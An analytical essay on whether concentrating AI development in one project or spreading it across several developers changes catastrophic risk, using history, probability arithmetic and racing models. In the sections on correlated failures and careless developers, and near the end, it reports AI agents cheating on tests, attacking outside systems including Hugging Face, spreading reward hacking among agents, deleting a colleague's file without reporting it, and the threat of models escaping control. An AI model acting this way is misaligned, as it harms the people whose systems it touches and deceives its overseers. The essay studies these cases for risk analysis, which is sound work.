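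Outsiders have so far needed the developer's consent to investigate AI accidents. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting three researchers to examine the Hugging Face incident, but Jackson and Ford note that the researchers had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts and over a million message board entries. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July and did not give them access to the unreleased model. They had to leave much of the reading to another OpenAI model, which had taken part in the incident. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would work on its premises under rules for settling disputes and publishing results. This is a considerable improvement, but organisations working at a developer's invitation still have less power than government inspectors.

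The nuclear power industry also polices itself. After Three Mile Island, the American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts from other companies to inspect each station. The utilities accepted this because a second accident anywhere would have turned the public against all of them. *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that AI companies now share the same kind of risk and could learn from the nuclear industry's example. A sole developer would have no peers to inspect it.

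### One large organisation or several small ones

If governments merged the leading AI developers into one project, it would very likely be secret, and secrecy can stop an organisation from learning even from its own experience. In 1983, tests at the Soviet nuclear power station at Ignalina showed that the emergency shutdown could briefly raise the reactor's power. A single state programme had designed and run Ignalina and similar stations, so sharing this finding did not require rivals to cooperate. Yet the designers did not correct the fault or make sure that operators at the other stations understood it. In April 1986, the reactor at Chernobyl exploded after its operators pressed the shutdown button.

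Big organisations are slow to accept that their plans are bad. In the 1950s the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) planned to send its bombers to overseas bases in a crisis, though a surprise attack could easily have destroyed those bases. Analysts at the RAND Corporation pointed this out, but SAC officers resisted because they feared interference and embarrassment. The plans changed only after the analysts appealed to air force leaders above SAC. A secret AI project would have fewer such analysts to challenge it, and employees who objected to its safety practices could not take their skills to a competitor.

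Several developers can check one another's work when they choose to, and one company's tests may catch faults that another's miss. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published what they found.

Small organisations can struggle to examine their models thoroughly, because few people can find subtle faults in a frontier model. If there were 200 such people and a thorough examination took 100, a single project could examine two models at once, but none of five companies with 40 each could thoroughly examine even one. A developer with a staff of 80 cannot produce a safety case that needs information from hundreds of people. New developers also lack experience, and unless companies share details of their accidents, each may have to suffer something like the Hugging Face attack before it takes the danger seriously. Competition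 makes these problems worse by shortening the time for tests.

But a large project would not necessarily use its experts well. Despite its large budget, NASA lost the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and, after making much the same mistake again, *Columbia* in 2003. On flights before each accident, managers had seen the fault that later destroyed the shuttle and had come to regard it as acceptable. Both times they were under pressure to keep to a schedule.

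A single secretive organisation can also be safe. The American and Soviet navies both ran closed nuclear programmes, but the US Navy has operated reactors at sea since the 1950s without a reactor accident, while Soviet submarines had several serious ones. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the American programme for three decades, interviewed its officers himself and had commanders write to him directly about problems. The contrast suggests that how an organisation treats bad news matters more than its size, but it is hard to guarantee in advance that an organisation will treat bad news well. Rickover's successors kept his standards, but a government that merged its AI companies would first have to rely on finding a leader like him.

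If accidents are the only concern, the case for one large project is therefore strongest when outside inspectors can see everything and have the authority to stop a training run. Without them, the project would have more staff but lose most of the people who could point out its mistakes. A few well-staffed companies that had to report their near misses to a common regulator would probably do better, especially if the regulator shared the lessons with all of them.

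## How the risks of several developers add up

Five well-run AI developers have five chances to cause a catastrophic accident, compared with one for a single developer. Arithmetic can partly show how much danger the other four add, but the answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

### Five developers at 2%

Suppose each of n developers has a chance p of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that a failure at one has no connection with a failure at another. The chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one causes it is

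1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 2%, the total risk is 2% for one developer, 4% for two, 9.6% for five and 18.3% for ten. While the total is small, each new developer adds nearly 2 percentage points.

Nobody knows the true value of p, but the comparison is still useful. If governments replaced the five developers with one project, the project would be the worse choice only if its own risk exceeded 9.6%, about five times the risk of each company it replaced. Someone who opposes a single project because large, secretive organisations have accidents therefore has to believe that its risk would be that high, or else reject one of the formula's assumptions, all of which are doubtful.

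The formula assigns a risk to each developer, but the danger comes from the systems they build. One project that trained five dangerous models, each with a 2% risk, would also have a total risk of 9.6%. A merger lowers the risk only if the merged project takes fewer dangerous steps than the separate companies would have taken in total. That seems plausible, because five companies would each have to pass through the same dangerous levels of capability, while one project would have to do it only once. But the merged project would also have all five companies' computers and might use them to train more models.

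### Failures with a common cause

Developers that use similar methods may fail together. Suppose that half of each developer's 2% risk comes from a flaw they all share, such as a training method that only appears sound, and the other half from its own mistakes. The total risk from five developers is then 5.9% instead of 9.6%, and each new developer adds only about 1 point. If all of the risk is shared, five developers together pose the same 2% risk as one.

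Similarity therefore weakens the case for having few developers. It also weakens the case for having many, because developers that fail together can't rescue one another. Safety techniques may also fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven techniques for aligning AI with human aims against seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses. One of the seven conditions is that safety reduces performance more than developers will accept.

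There is decent evidence that models from different companies make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Having the same developer raised agreement by only 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

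Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two models could score 100% on this measure even if they almost never err on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure: of the questions that at least one model gets wrong, the share on which both give the same wrong answer. Wrong answers in an exam are also very different from catastrophes, so these figures need careful interpretation.

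Cheating is closer to the behaviour that worries people. In July 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported on hacking tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All five broke the rules in some runs, for instance by searching the internet for the answer or attacking systems outside the task. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the tests, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 frontier models on similar tasks, and all but one cheated. A fault this common probably comes from something the developers share, most likely reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for a result it got by cheating.

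Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another after training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Agents from different companies increasingly work in the same online spaces, so one company's faulty model could set off failures in another's. Their risks would then be linked even if they trained their models quite differently.

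### The most careless developer

The formula also uses the same p for every developer. When the risks differ, the total is one minus the product of each developer's chance of avoiding catastrophe. With four careful developers at 0.5% each and a careless one at 8%, the average is still 2% and the total is 9.8%, about the same as before, but most of it now comes from the careless developer. Removing that developer would lower the total to 2.0%, while removing one of the careful ones would lower it only to 9.4%.

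Merging developers would reduce the total risk only slightly if the worst developer stayed out, and that developer may well be the one least willing to join. If the four careful companies became one project with a risk of 0.5% and the careless company remained separate, the total would fall only from 9.8% to 8.5%.

Developers differ widely in how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which the AI security company Gray Swan measures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Open-weight models ranged from 16.6%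 to 44.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The highest rate, 62.8%, is nearly 80 times the lowest, 0.8%. This doesn't show that the risk of catastrophe differs by the same factor, because deleting a colleague's file and escaping human control are very different failures. The estimates are also rough. The 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But errors of that size can't explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates, so giving every developer the same p is hard to defend.

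It is much harder to say which developer is the careless one, because their ranking changes with the test. In AISI's hacking tests, every OpenAI model cheated more often than either Anthropic model. Gray Swan tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, and Google's newest models were among the most resistant. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. It has a written policy for managing this conflict of interest.

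The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the most recent independent grading of company practice. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as how they test for dangerous abilities and whether they protect whistleblowers. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed, and Mistral came last with 0.33. In the section on preventing existential catastrophe, no company scored above D+ and six of the nine failed.

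These grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, which measures agreement with a campaign more than safe engineering. The index also leaves out Moonshot, the developer of the leading open-weight model. For now, the three companies with failing grades do not lead the capability rankings, which limits the harm their carelessness could do. That protection lasts only until their models can cause a catastrophe, and models a few months behind the frontier will reach any given level of danger a few months after the leading models do.

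Careful developers can also become less careful. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger limit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the companies' voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. Some of the new conditions depend on what competitors do, so the developers' risks are not independent of each other.

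### Differences within one company

Cheating rates can vary almost as much among one company's models as across the industry. They ranged from 8.0% to 62.8% of runs for Google's models and from 4.1% to 14.1% for Anthropic's. Yet Google got the same overall grade as OpenAI in the safety index, so a company's grade is a poor guide to how any particular model will behave.

A merger would not remove this spread. A single project would still build many models, including cheap, fast ones for routine work, and its worst widely used model could account for most of its risk, just as the most careless company can account for most of the industry's. Testing its flagship for safety would reveal little about the others. More hopefully, if one company can build both a model that cheats in 8% of runs and one that cheats in 63%, much of the difference probably comes from how it trained each model, which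 is easier to change than the character of a whole organisation.

### When other developers can help

The assumption so far has been that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. That may be wrong if other developers can detect a dangerous system and help to stop it. Suppose they can always contain a single failure, so that a catastrophe requires at least two. If each of five developers has an independent 2% chance of failure, the chance of at least two failures is under 0.4%. A sole developer with a 2% chance of failure has nobody to contain it, so in this case five developers are about five times safer than one.

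Perfect containment is too much to expect, but five developers can be as safe as one if the others contain about 80% of each developer's failures. The required share rises with the number of developers, from about 50% for two to about 90% for ten. If defence against AI is as hard as it looks in biology, 80% seems far out of reach, though it may be achievable for attacks on software.

Shared flaws limit how much containment can reduce the total risk. If the other developers contain 95% of failures and all failures are independent, the total risk from five developers falls to 0.5%. If half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw they all share, the total can't fall below 1%, because that flaw would make all five fail together and leave none to contain the failure.

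Timing also matters. Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, describes a world in which a very large number of people can build dangerous AI before anyone can build a safe version. If a hundred builders each carried a 2% risk, the total risk would be 87%. She also considers a case in which someone builds a safe system first, but it can't protect people from the unsafe ones that soon follow. In that case, a careful leader does not help much unless it can use its lead to stop the others or make them safer.

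Developers might reduce their risks by sharing what they learn. If five developers studied one another's near misses and this halved each one's risk from 2% to 1%, their combined risk would be 4.9%. To match a single developer at 2%, shared lessons would have to cut each one's risk to 0.4%, a fifth of the original. That would be hard to achieve, particularly because developers can learn only from mistakes the world survives.

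Sharing successes may help more. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 30% chance of finding a reliable way to align very capable systems. The chance that at least one finds it is 83%, so adding developers raises the chance of a solution by the same arithmetic that raises the combined risk. This helps only if the discovery comes in time, the finder shares it and the others adopt it. A company might hesitate to share a commercially valuable method with its competitors. The developers also have to try different approaches, because if all five try the same one, their combined chance is little better than 30%.

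### The unilateralist's curse

A developer can cause harm through a bad decision as well as through an accident. Imagine that five developers have each built a model that can help people make biological weapons, and that each must decide whether to publish its weights. Publishing would do more harm than good, and the other developers couldn't undo it. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe to publish, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, compared with 10% for a sole developer.

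Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse*. In their model, everyone wants what is best for the world. Each person estimates an action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. One person is enough to carry out the action, so it happens whenever the most optimistic estimate is positive. If the action's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of acting by mistake. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

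One of their examples comes from nuclear history. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, thought the secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether that was a mistake. They were surer that Thomas Austin made one in 1859 when he released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, which many others could have done but hadn't. He expected the rabbits to do little harm.

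The curse would be much weaker if the developers decided together. If all five voted on whether publication was safe and accepted the result, the group would be wrong only if at least three of them were. The chance of that is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a sole developer. Having five judgements is therefore an advantage as long as no developer can act alone. The advantage disappears if all five rely on the same misleading safety test.

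Developers that can't vote could still allow for the unilateralist's curse by demanding stronger evidence before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that, when the values of possible actions and the errors in judging them are equally spread out, two people should each act only if their estimate of an action's value is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues against treating the curse as a flaw in all collective action, because people who know how fallible they are will hold back. But AI developers also profit from releasing models, which lowers their threshold for acting, so the curse may be worse in practice than in calculations that assume everyone is altruistic.

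A more basic objection, made in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is that people who defied the majority have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded that Galileo would apparently have kept quiet if he had followed their advice. But they added that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse may have done good by offsetting too much deference to authority. For AI, the size of the possible loss seems to matter more than the historical average. Societies could recover from most bad ideas that a lone dissenter spread, but no one can recall a model's weights after they are published.

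### When one developer can block something good

The same problem arises when an action needs everyone's consent. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with the Norse god Baldr, who could have returned from the dead if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused. If five developers each independently have a 10% chance of rejecting a good agreement, the agreement has a 41% chance of failing.

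Giving each of the five developers a veto over releases would make a harmful release extremely unlikely, because all five would have to misjudge it, but it would also block 41% of the releases that would do good. A veto makes most sense where a mistaken release would be catastrophic and a mistaken refusal would mean losing only some money or time.

A single developer's refusal can block a joint pause in AI development. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. These offers all depend on other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on terms everyone can verify. If a worthwhile pause needed the consent of all nine companies in the safety index, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly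 refusing, the pause would fail 61% of the time.

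## How rivalry changes speed and safety

Rivals may change each developer's risk, which the arithmetic of separate risks holds fixed. A developer is racing if it develops faster, or does less safety work, than it would without rivals. If racing doubled the risk of each of five developers from 2% to 4%, their total risk would rise from 9.6% to 18.5%.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recalls that in 1942 Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, learned that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Compton first thought that even Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of mankind. He later decided to accept a risk of up to about three in a million, and the work continued because the calculated risk was slightly lower. Polborn thinks such precision was a fantasy, because the real danger was that the physicists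 had the wrong theory. Bomb designers did get the theory wrong in 1954, when the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the predicted force. It is hard to imagine Compton accepting any such risk if he had not feared a German bomb, but Germany had largely given up on building one by the end of 1942.

Formal models of racing assume that each developer does what serves it best, given what the others do. Economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would do better by changing only its own.

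### More teams, more enmity, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) introduced the model that many later ones start from. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

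A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε ÷ µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

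s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. In a crowded race, a team is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter, so it has less reason to take them.

More information about capabilities usually raises the chance of disaster. With µ at 2 and full enmity, two teams that know nothing take no risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting safety. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the chance is 42%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety until the rival gives up. With five teams, the chance is 60% when they know nothing and 67% in each of the other two cases.

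Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, more teams can be safer. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and µ at 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five, since only weak teams cut corners and the best of five is rarely weak. With µ at 2, the risk instead rises from 19% for two teams to 44% for five. Sharing information can also help when e and µ are both low. For two teams with e at 0.5 and µ at 1, the risk is 56% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if both know everything.

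Armstrong and colleagues concluded that merging teams would usually reduce the danger. But their model assumes a single race in which each team chooses its level of safety once and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Frontier developers release new systems several times a year, and the second-best system may be dangerous too.

### Why two rivals may be worse than ten

In Polborn's model, every developer ends up with a product, and any one of these products can cause a catastrophe that ruins all the developers. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but nobody knows how loose they can be before they lead to a catastrophe. The overall risk depends only on the loosest restrictions, so a developer that is more careful than its rivals weakens its product without making anyone safer. All the developers therefore end up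 with equally loose restrictions, at a level that depends on the developer most eager to win.

In the simplest version, the chance of catastrophe is

1 ÷ [1 + N² × (1 + v ÷ N) ÷ ((N − 1) × d × v)]

where N is the number of developers, v is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and d is how strongly the competition favours the strongest product. If winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost (v = 0.1) and strength is very decisive (d = 30), the risk is 42% with two developers, 32% with five and 21% with ten. If strength is much less decisive (d = 3), it falls from 6.7% with two to 2.6% with ten. A sole developer would win whatever it did, so it would have no reason to take any risk.

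Extra rivals make development safer here because each developer has less to gain from recklessness. With ten developers, being slightly stronger is unlikely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe is still fatal to a developer no matter how many others die with it.

This corrects the idea that every added rival must increase racing, but Polborn generously assumes that developers settle on the safest equilibrium available. There is always another in which every developer is as reckless as possible, and ten developers would probably find it harder than two to settle on the safest one. The result also requires newcomers to be no keener to win than the developers already there. If two developers with v at 0.1 face a third with v at 0.2, and d is 3, the risk rises from 6.7% to 11%.

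### Releasing early or letting a rival go first

Rivalry also affects when a developer releases a finished model. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each release a product now, or test it and release it later. Testing may miss a danger that release would reveal, and whichever firm releases first keeps a larger share of the market.

Suppose two firms have products so similar that either both are safe or neither is, and the chance that they are unsafe is 30%. A safe product earns 100 in each of two periods. An unsafe one costs 300, after which its maker withdraws it. If both firms release immediately, they split the gains and losses, and each can expect 25. If both wait one period for a perfect test, each can expect 35. But if the first to release keeps 90% of the market, a firm that releases early while its rival waits can expect 43, and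 the rival can expect 7. Each firm therefore does better by releasing early whatever its rival does, so both release early and can expect only 25.

If tests reveal nothing and the first firm to release keeps only 60% of the market, a firm does better by waiting. It can expect to earn 28 if it lets its rival go first and follows only if the product proves safe, compared with 25 if both release at the same time, so it leaves the risk to its rival. Choi and colleagues find cases in which only one firm releases early, or neither does, although their combined earnings would be higher if both did.

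Whether rival firms rush or wait depends on how dangerous the technology seems. They rush when the chance that it is unsafe is low, and wait for one another as that chance rises. When it is higher still, neither would release early even if they decided together. Firms with similar technology are more likely to rush, because an early lead is worth most when the rival's product will also turn out to be safe. Developers that share methods may therefore race harder as well as fail together.

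Free-riding is a safeguard only if the world survives the first firm's experiment. The firms in this model can withdraw a product after it has done harm, but a developer can't withdraw published weights.

### The critical number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that the industry has a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety delays AGI but lowers the chance that it ends in catastrophe. When more firms share the same pool, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

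In the model, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if it is safe, but every firm loses 300 if it causes a catastrophe. Building it is worthwhile as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 25%. The critical number of firms is the number at which competition pushes the chance above that level. It depends on the size of the prize and the loss, and on how much the firms' resources can improve safety. At a 30% chance, building AGI is worth 70 − 90 = −20, but a firm that drops out while an equally careless rival builds it can expect −90. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, firms may as well take part and hope to win.

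A worse catastrophe would not change the firms' decision. If the loss were 3,000 instead of 300, a firm would face −830 if it built AGI and −900 if its rival did, so building it would still be better by 70. The loss cancels out because the risk is the same whichever firm builds AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds the same cancellation in a race between states. But this holds only if the rival is sure to go ahead with the same risk. If dropping out makes it less likely that anyone builds a dangerous system, the size of the catastrophe matters again.

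The critical number of firms also affects what governments should do about computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above the critical number it makes AGI more dangerous. Restricting chips could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

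Polborn worked on both papers, which reach different conclusions about the effect of extra rivals. In the earlier model, developers have no budget to divide, so careful developers give up only strength. The effect of more developers on recklessness may therefore depend on whether they bring their own resources or compete for the same chips and researchers.

### When two firms hold back

In most of these models, firms choose only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. The top speed is 1, and safety knowledge advances at a slower, steady rate g. There is no danger while safety knowledge can handle the most capable model. When it can't, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

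Let a be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, b the rate at which they shrink with its rival's, and λ the constant risk that would hurt a racing firm's prospects as much as the actual risk does. The outcome then depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g) × (a − b), the firms race, and they can't sustain a lasting agreement to keep pace with safety.
- If λ is between that and (1 − g) × a, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
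- If λ is above (1 − g) × a, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, but holding back is.

With a at 2, b at 1 and g at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If g, the rate at which safety knowledge advances, rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because the firms give up less by waiting for it.

Even under a constant risk that counts as "low" in this model, firms that race forever will almost certainly meet disaster eventually. The risk counts as low because the disaster comes, on average, too late to outweigh the profits they make before it.

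Holding back may also require the leader to give up its lead. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, a leader that has gone slightly beyond what is safe stops and lets its rival catch up. Both then advance only as safety knowledge does. If safety is too far behind, the leader keeps racing. This suggests that firms are more likely to agree to slow down before they have gone far past what they can control.

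Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can keep a new model private for long enough, it can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can sustain restraint only if this delay is short. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing more about rivals usually increases the danger, but the teams in their model decide only once, so they can use information only to compete harder. Firms that meet repeatedly can use it to check that the other is still holding back.

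### What one more lab adds in Gan's model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much harder each lab races when another joins. The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

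Delay has value because safety research continues during it. Gan calls this the value of a month, V: the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard, a measure of accumulated danger. The slower a lab is already going, the less another month usually adds. Racing labs end up at the speed where

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side is the hurdle, the reduction in hazard that a lab demands before it accepts another month of delay. The symbols mean:

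- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%, which reflects that labs prefer to earn their money sooner.
- κ (kappa) is how much an early finish improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize. Gan sets it at 0.075 a month, so a lead of a year multiplies the odds against a rival by about 2.5.
- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. It is 0.5 for three labs.

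The formula comes from one lab's decision about whether to finish a month earlier. The lab gains r from earning sooner and κ(N − 1)π ÷ N from better odds of winning. The industry's hazard rises by only V ÷ N, because the lab accounts for one Nth of the total. The lab keeps speeding up until this added hazard equals its total gain, and multiplying both sides by N gives the formula. For three labs, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month.

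If a common speed limit instead binds all the labs, no lab can gain on another and they take the whole hazard into account, so the hurdle is only r.

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
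| Four labs racing | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These probabilities are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would race at the speed in that example. The model is therefore not evidence that three labs carry a 75% risk. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the hurdle for three labs drops from 8.3% to 1.7%, and the common rule lowers the risk to about 4%. Below a starting risk of about 12%, no value of κ fits the assumed speed.

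The direction of the results is more informative than the exact numbers. Labs race because they compete for the prize and because each ignores the danger it imposes on the others. In the 75% case, removing only the competition lowers the risk to 12%, while only making each lab account for the danger to others lowers it to 33%, so sharing the winnings might help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines a promise by firms to share exceptionally large profits from AI. When no firm is clearly ahead, such a promise can in theory bring full safety and still leave every firm better off on average.

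Gan also finds that labs offset part of any gain in safety by racing faster. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the three labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Audits such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026 would have the same weakness. One lab slowing down alone lowers the risk only a little. If one of the three slows almost to a stop, the others cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%.

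The table holds the total hazard at a given speed constant, however many labs there are. That isolates the effect of rivalry but leaves out the extra danger of having more systems. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, the hurdle is about 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three, each lab's expected winnings shrink enough to make it slightly more careful. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs, because the extra hazard outweighs the extra care.

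More surprisingly, publishing research could slow the labs down. If every lab immediately published all its findings on capability, none could gain a lead by racing. Each lab's research would also advance the whole industry, so each would have to take the full hazard into account. The hurdle would fall to r, and the labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

In practice, publication would fall well short of this. Even a short delay gives the publishing lab a head start, and labs would have a reason to keep their best findings private. Foreign rivals could read the findings without publishing their own. The model also counts only the risk that developers lose control of AI, so it leaves out any misuse that publication makes easier. The model is still a good reason not to assume that secrecy between developers makes them safer.

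### Races to the top

None of the models above includes a commercial reason for firms to be safer than their rivals. Developers often say that such reasons exist and that competition can become a race to the top. Rivals can expose one another's failures, publish safety research that everyone can use, and win customers by being more reliable. A sole developer would face less of this pressure.

In an unpublished note, *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that competing companies are unlikely to keep cutting safety to very low levels. That outcome would be so bad for all of them that they would prefer almost any alternative, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out or agreeing to publish their safety research. But companies may be unable to enforce an agreement even if they all prefer one, which is the same commitment problem that leads states into preventive wars.

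Some evidence suggests that scrutiny by rivals works. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly, and xAI published a report the next month. The criticism may not have prompted the report, and xAI still received a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute a year later. OpenAI and Anthropic also ran safety tests on each other's models in 2025, though both companies had to agree to them.

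Developers also copy one another's safety policies. In September 2023, Anthropic published rules for what it would do as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But developers also copy one another in weakening these policies. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By July 2026, all three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

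Customers reward some kinds of safety. A business doesn't want an agent that deletes a colleague's files, and the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less in Gray Swan's tests than most of their rivals. But users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, which is partly why OpenAI released it. And although customers can judge failures they see every week, they can't tell whether a model has a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 100 chance of escaping its developer's control, so a company gains little in sales by reducing that risk.

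Rivalry has sped up releases. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would bring some releases forward. That December he declared a "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks. That year, OpenAI also gave its testers much less time than before.

Two decisions OpenAI made in 2026 suggest that it cared about more than winning the AI race. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's test results.

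But both delays were short, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Axios reported Pachocki's warning. Developers that keep racing while asking for limits are behaving much as Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn would expect. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that competition improves the kinds of safety that customers and rivals can see, but leaves developers less time to find less visible safety problems.

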